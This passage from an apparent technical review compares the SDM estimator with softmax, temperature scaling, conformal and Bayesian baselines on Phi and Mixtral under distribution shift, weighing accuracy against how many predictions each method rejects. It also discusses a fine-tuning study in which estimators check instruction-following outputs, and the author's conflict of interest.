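| Plain adaptor, RAPS | 32% | 68% | 48% | 32% | 76% | 63% |
| Bayesian last layer | 7% | 94% | 89% | 12% | 96% | 79% |
| SDM estimator | 1% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 95% | 94.9% |

With temperature scaling, Phi's own logits accepted 79% of the tweets, and 16% of those were misclassified. Phi labelled 73% of all tweets negative, although only half were. Temperature scaling can't correct a bias towards one label. The prompt may have contributed to the bias, since it describes every tweet as a movie review.

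The plain adaptor reacted to the shift. With Phi and softmax, it accepted 84% of reviews but only 9% of tweets, and 15% of the accepted predictions were still wrong. APS and RAPS accepted more tweets and made more mistakes, because their coverage target doesn't apply to single-label sets alone.

The SDM estimator with Phi accepted roughly 50 tweets and was right on all of them, but that isn't quite enough to show that it met the target. With no errors in 48 predictions, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true accuracy is 94%. With Mixtral, the estimator narrowly missed the target on negative tweets. Its accuracy there was 94.87%, which corresponds to 37 correct out of 39.

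The SDM estimator accepted very few of the tweets. When Phi's SDM adaptor accepts all of them, it labels 88% correctly, or about 4,200 tweets. The estimator rejected nearly all of these correct predictions to avoid fewer than 600 mistakes, so it was reliable on the tweets but provided little information about them.

Other versions of the Bayesian last layer gave very different results. Schmaltz tried a stronger penalty and a "generative" version, which models where the hidden states of each class lie. With Phi, the generative version accepted 43% of the tweets and was right on 68% of those. With Mixtral, it accepted 19% and was right on 97% of those, with a lowest conditional accuracy of 93%. The Mixtral version missed the target but accepted about ten times as many tweets as the SDM estimator. No Bayesian version met the target on tweets with either model.

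### True-or-false statements

The next table covers the 245 statements that a language model wrote:

| Method | Phi: accepted | Phi: accuracy | Phi: lowest | Mixtral: accepted | Mixtral: accuracy | Mixtral: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own logits, softmax | 97% | 84% | 73% | 100% | 73% | 48% |
| Own logits, temperature | 76% | 88% | 79% | 93% | 75% | 46% |
| Own logits, APS | 50% | 89% | 82% | 34% | 90% | 80% |
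| Own logits, RAPS | 47% | 90% | 81% | 35% | 80% | 66% |
| Plain adaptor, softmax | 41% | 87% | 40% | 42% | 89% | 68% |
| Plain adaptor, temperature | 36% | 88% | 38% | 39% | 91% | 70% |
| Plain adaptor, APS | 52% | 79% | 26% | 59% | 83% | 62% |
| Plain adaptor, RAPS | 53% | 76% | 36% | 57% | 84% | 65% |
| Bayesian last layer | 38% | 88% | 35% | 35% | 94% | 85% |
| SDM estimator, target 0.95 | 12% | 100% | 100% | 0% | – | – |
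| SDM estimator, target 0.94 | – | – | – | 19% | 96% | 80% |

Some of these methods were much less accurate on false statements than they were overall. Phi's plain adaptor with softmax was right on 87% of the statements it accepted, but about 20 of the accepted statements were false, and it labelled roughly 12 of those true.

The SDM estimator with Phi accepted about 29 statements and was right on all of them, but with so few, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its accuracy for accepted statements is only 0.90.

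The estimator accepted only predictions of "true", and all of them were correct. The test therefore can't show how reliable an accepted prediction of "false" would be. In the calibration set, the estimator had accepted more "false" predictions than "true" ones.

Mixtral had no accepted region at 0.95. At 0.94 it accepted 19% of the statements. Of the ten accepted statements it labelled false, two were true, which is an accuracy of 80%. A method with a true accuracy of 94% would make at least two mistakes in ten about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a failure.

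### Different adaptors or a better rule?

Part of the SDM estimator's advantage on tweets may come from its adaptor. The table gives accuracy when each classifier accepts everything:

| Model and test set | Own logits | Plain adaptor | Bayesian network | SDM adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, tweets | 76% | 59% | 64% | 88% |
| Phi, statements | 83% | 62% | 64% | 79% |
| Phi, shuffled reviews | 59% | 82% | 81% | 66% |
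| Mixtral, tweets | 67% | 70% | 72% | 77% |
| Mixtral, statements | 73% | 71% | 77% | 76% |
| Mixtral, shuffled reviews | 67% | 81% | 83% | 80% |

With Phi, the SDM adaptor was 29 points more accurate on tweets than the plain adaptor, so it had far fewer mistakes to filter out. SDM training may have produced a better classifier, though on shuffled reviews the same adaptor was 16 points less accurate than the plain one. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because Schmaltz kept the best of ten training runs for each adaptor, as judged on familiar data, and runs that look equally good there may differ greatly in accuracy on tweets. The paper reports only the chosen run, so the size of this variation is unknown.

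Schmaltz also tried simpler acceptance rules on the SDM adaptor, which allows a comparison with the classifier held fixed. One rule applies ordinary softmax to the adaptor's logits. Another multiplies the logits by the distance term $d$ first but ignores similarity. A third uses the full SDM confidence without the similarity cutoff. All three accept a prediction at 0.95 or above. Each cell gives the accepted share, with the lowest conditional accuracy in brackets:

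| Model and rule | Familiar reviews | Tweets | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, softmax | 96% (97%) | 87% (87%) | 65% (75%) |
| Phi, distance only | 54% (99%) | under 1% (100%) | 3% (100%) |
| Phi, SDM confidence | 81% (99%) | 2% (98%) | 16% (75%) |
| Phi, SDM estimator | 68% (99%) | 1% (100%) | 12% (100%) |
| Mixtral, softmax | 98% (96%) | 91% (74%) | 74% (67%) |
| Mixtral, distance only | 77% (99%) | 2% (78%) | 4% (0%) |
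| Mixtral, SDM confidence | 90% (98%) | 8% (96%) | 27% (88%) |
| Mixtral, SDM estimator | 74% (98%) | 2% (94.9%) | 0% |

The better adaptor only partly explains the results. With softmax, Phi's SDM adaptor accepted 87% of the tweets and missed the target, while the two rules that use SDM confidence met it. The distance term alone rejected nearly all the tweets. For Phi, similarity helped mainly by raising the accepted share of familiar reviews from 54% to 81%.

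The similarity cutoff is harder to justify from these results. Without it, SDM confidence accepted more familiar reviews and more tweets, and still met the target on both with both models. The cutoff helped only on the statements. Phi's 75% accuracy there without the cutoff comes from one mistake in four "false" predictions. With Mixtral, SDM confidence without the cutoff made about five mistakes in 67 predictions, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the cutoff is useful.

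### Shuffled text

The SDM estimator accepted fewer than 1% of the shuffled reviews. It was right on all the reviews it accepted, but it rejected hundreds of predictions that another method could safely accept. Phi's plain adaptor with softmax accepted 25% of the reviews, about 400, and was right on 97% of those. All four of its conditional accuracies were at least 97%, so it met the target. The Bayesian last layer also met the target and accepted 18%.

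The plain adaptor's success didn't carry over to Mixtral or to other kinds of text. With Mixtral, it accepted 43% of the same shuffled reviews, but its lowest conditional accuracy was 83%, and it accepted 7% of shuffled tweets and was right on 66% of those. The SDM estimator made no mistakes on the shuffled tweets it accepted with either model, but it accepted fewer than 1% of them.

The correct label for every shuffled statement is "false". With softmax, Phi's plain adaptor accepted 24% of the shuffled statements and labelled four out of five of those true. The SDM estimator rejected them all at a target of 0.95. Mixtral, using its own logits, accepted them all and labelled 98% false. This isn't good evidence that Mixtral detects scrambled text, since it also labelled 76% of the intact statements false.

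Schmaltz describes the SDM estimator as an effective detector of out-of-distribution text. By that standard, rejecting the shuffled reviews is a success, even though it discards many correct predictions.

### What a rejection costs

Schmaltz argues that rejecting every prediction is better than unexpectedly falling below the target accuracy. This is reasonable if mistakes do serious harm and rejections do little. A pipeline could also pass rejected documents to a slower, more capable model before sending any to a person.

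The threshold itself implies a price. By the reasoning behind EURO, the utility measure that Subramani and colleagues proposed, a threshold of 0.95 suits someone for whom one wrong acceptance cancels out 19 right ones. The table applies this price to 1,000 inputs with Phi:

| Method | Net right answers, familiar reviews | Net right answers, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adaptor, softmax | 672 | −180 |
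| SDM confidence | 648 | 16 |
| SDM estimator | 544 | 10 |

The plain adaptor accepts 90 of 1,000 tweets and gets 76.5 right and 13.5 wrong on average. If each correct prediction scores 1 and each wrong one scores −19, its total is 76.5 − 19 × 13.5 = −180.

On a mixture of reviews and tweets, the SDM estimator beats the plain adaptor only if tweets make up more than about 40% of the inputs. SDM confidence without the cutoff beats the plain adaptor once tweets make up more than about 11%. These break-even points are rough, because the paper rounds accuracies to whole percentages and a single mistake counts so heavily. Still, they suggest that the full estimator is worth its extra rejections only where large shifts are common or mistakes count even more heavily.

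A stricter threshold on the plain adaptor might achieve a similar trade-off. Without needing any labelled tweets, an operator could raise the threshold until the adaptor accepted only 68% of familiar reviews, as the SDM estimator does. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so some of the SDM estimator's robustness may come from accepting fewer inputs overall.

The choice of baselines also favours the SDM estimator. None of them measures how far an input is from stored training examples, unlike Gasparin and Detommaso's distance-aware calibration. Schmaltz trained the plain adaptors and Bayesian networks with the SDM adaptor's learning rate, which may not have been the best for them.

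Schmaltz designed the method, ran the tests and works for Reexpress AI, the company behind the SDM software. This gives Schmaltz an interest in the outcome, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. The paper also reports results that count against the method. Schmaltz has published the code, and both language models are open, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

### Checking generated sentences

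In the later fine-tuning study, Schmaltz used the SDM estimator to judge whether a language model had followed an instruction to put the last three words of a sentence back in order. For example, if the sentence opens with "Neat plans" and the scrambled words are "fail luck. without", the right answer is "Neat plans fail without luck." A program checks each answer against the original sentence, and the estimator has to predict the result with a target accuracy of 0.99.

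The familiar test set had 2,000 Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 60 words, about 19 on average. The shifted set had 2,000 sentences, each 60 words long. This change in length is close to pure covariate shift, since the rule for a correct answer doesn't depend on length.

Schmaltz tested Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model with 5.1 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. One fine-tuning method used only right answers. The other, contrastive masking, also included wrong answers labeled as wrong, but for these it trained the model to produce only the label.

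There was also a control test that didn't depend on the models' own answers. Its sentences were half correct and half randomly misordered, and Schmaltz fitted separate estimators for it. The table gives results from the first of two fine-tuning runs, averaged over six estimators per model:

| Language model | Answers correct, familiar | Accepted, familiar | Accepted, 60 words | Control: accepted, familiar | Control: accepted, 60 words |
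|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 0.2% | 63% | 20% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Gemma, right answers only | 90% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 10% |
| Gemma, contrastive | 94% | 5% | 0.2% | 76% | 55% |
| Phi, base | 27% | 0% | 0% | 52% | 10% |
| Phi, right answers only | 92% | under 0.1% | 0% | 63% | 8% |
| Phi, contrastive | 93% | 9% | 0% | 72% | 18% |

For base Gemma, the accepted share fell from 63% to 20% on the long sentences, and nearly all the accepted verdicts were right. But base Gemma almost never solved the task, so nearly all of these verdicts were detected failures. Always answering "failure" would have been right on 99.8% of the familiar sentences, which exceeds the target without rejecting any.

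The estimators also accepted a few "success" verdicts for base Gemma. On the familiar sentences, each estimator accepted three or four, and only 61% of these were right. All the "success" verdicts accepted on the long sentences were wrong. The numbers are tiny, but they show that overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy for one predicted label is poor.

The control is better evidence of robustness because its classes are balanced. For every model, the estimators accepted a smaller share of verdicts on the long sentences, and the accepted verdicts were still almost 100% accurate. But randomly misordered sentences are probably easier to recognise than the mistakes a fine-tuned model makes. When the estimators judged the models' own answers, they accepted at most 9% of the familiar answers from any fine-tuned model in the table, although at least 90% of those answers were correct.

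Contrastive masking raised the accepted share without consistently improving or harming the answers. This suggests that how a language model is fine-tuned can affect how informative a later estimator is. Schmaltz didn't test rival calibration methods here, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted more.

The accepted share can also vary widely by chance. Schmaltz trained six estimators for the contrastive Phi model on the same data, with different random starting weights. On a set of 720 short test sentences, they accepted between 4 and 144 answers, or 0.6% to 20%. Their accuracy on accepted answers averaged 94%, below the target of 99%, but this average weights the estimator with four accepted answers the same as the others. Pooling all the accepted answers gives 97.7%.

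All the mistakes in that test came from the same two answers. One was "Soap can wash away most dirt", where the original ended in "most dirt away". The other correctly capitalised "June", which was in lower case in the original. Schmaltz reasonably counts these as flaws in the exact-match test, since a person would probably accept both answers.

### Models with hidden weights

*Introspectable, Updatable, and Uncertainty-aware Classification of Language Model Instruction-following* (Schmaltz, 2026) presents open-source software for using SDM estimators with commercial models that don't expose their hidden states. The software combines the outputs of several closed models with the internal representations of an open one to estimate whether a response followed its instructions. AI agents can call it as a tool, and users can look up labelled examples to check a result.

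Schmaltz also released OpenVerification1, a balanced dataset of more than two million examples, as a starting point for building estimators for particular fields. Schmaltz describes the indirect approach as more reliable than asking a model to state its confidence, which is a fairly easy standard to meet given how poorly stated percentages did in Zollo and colleagues' tests. Schmaltz acknowledges that using the closed models' own hidden states would be more robust.
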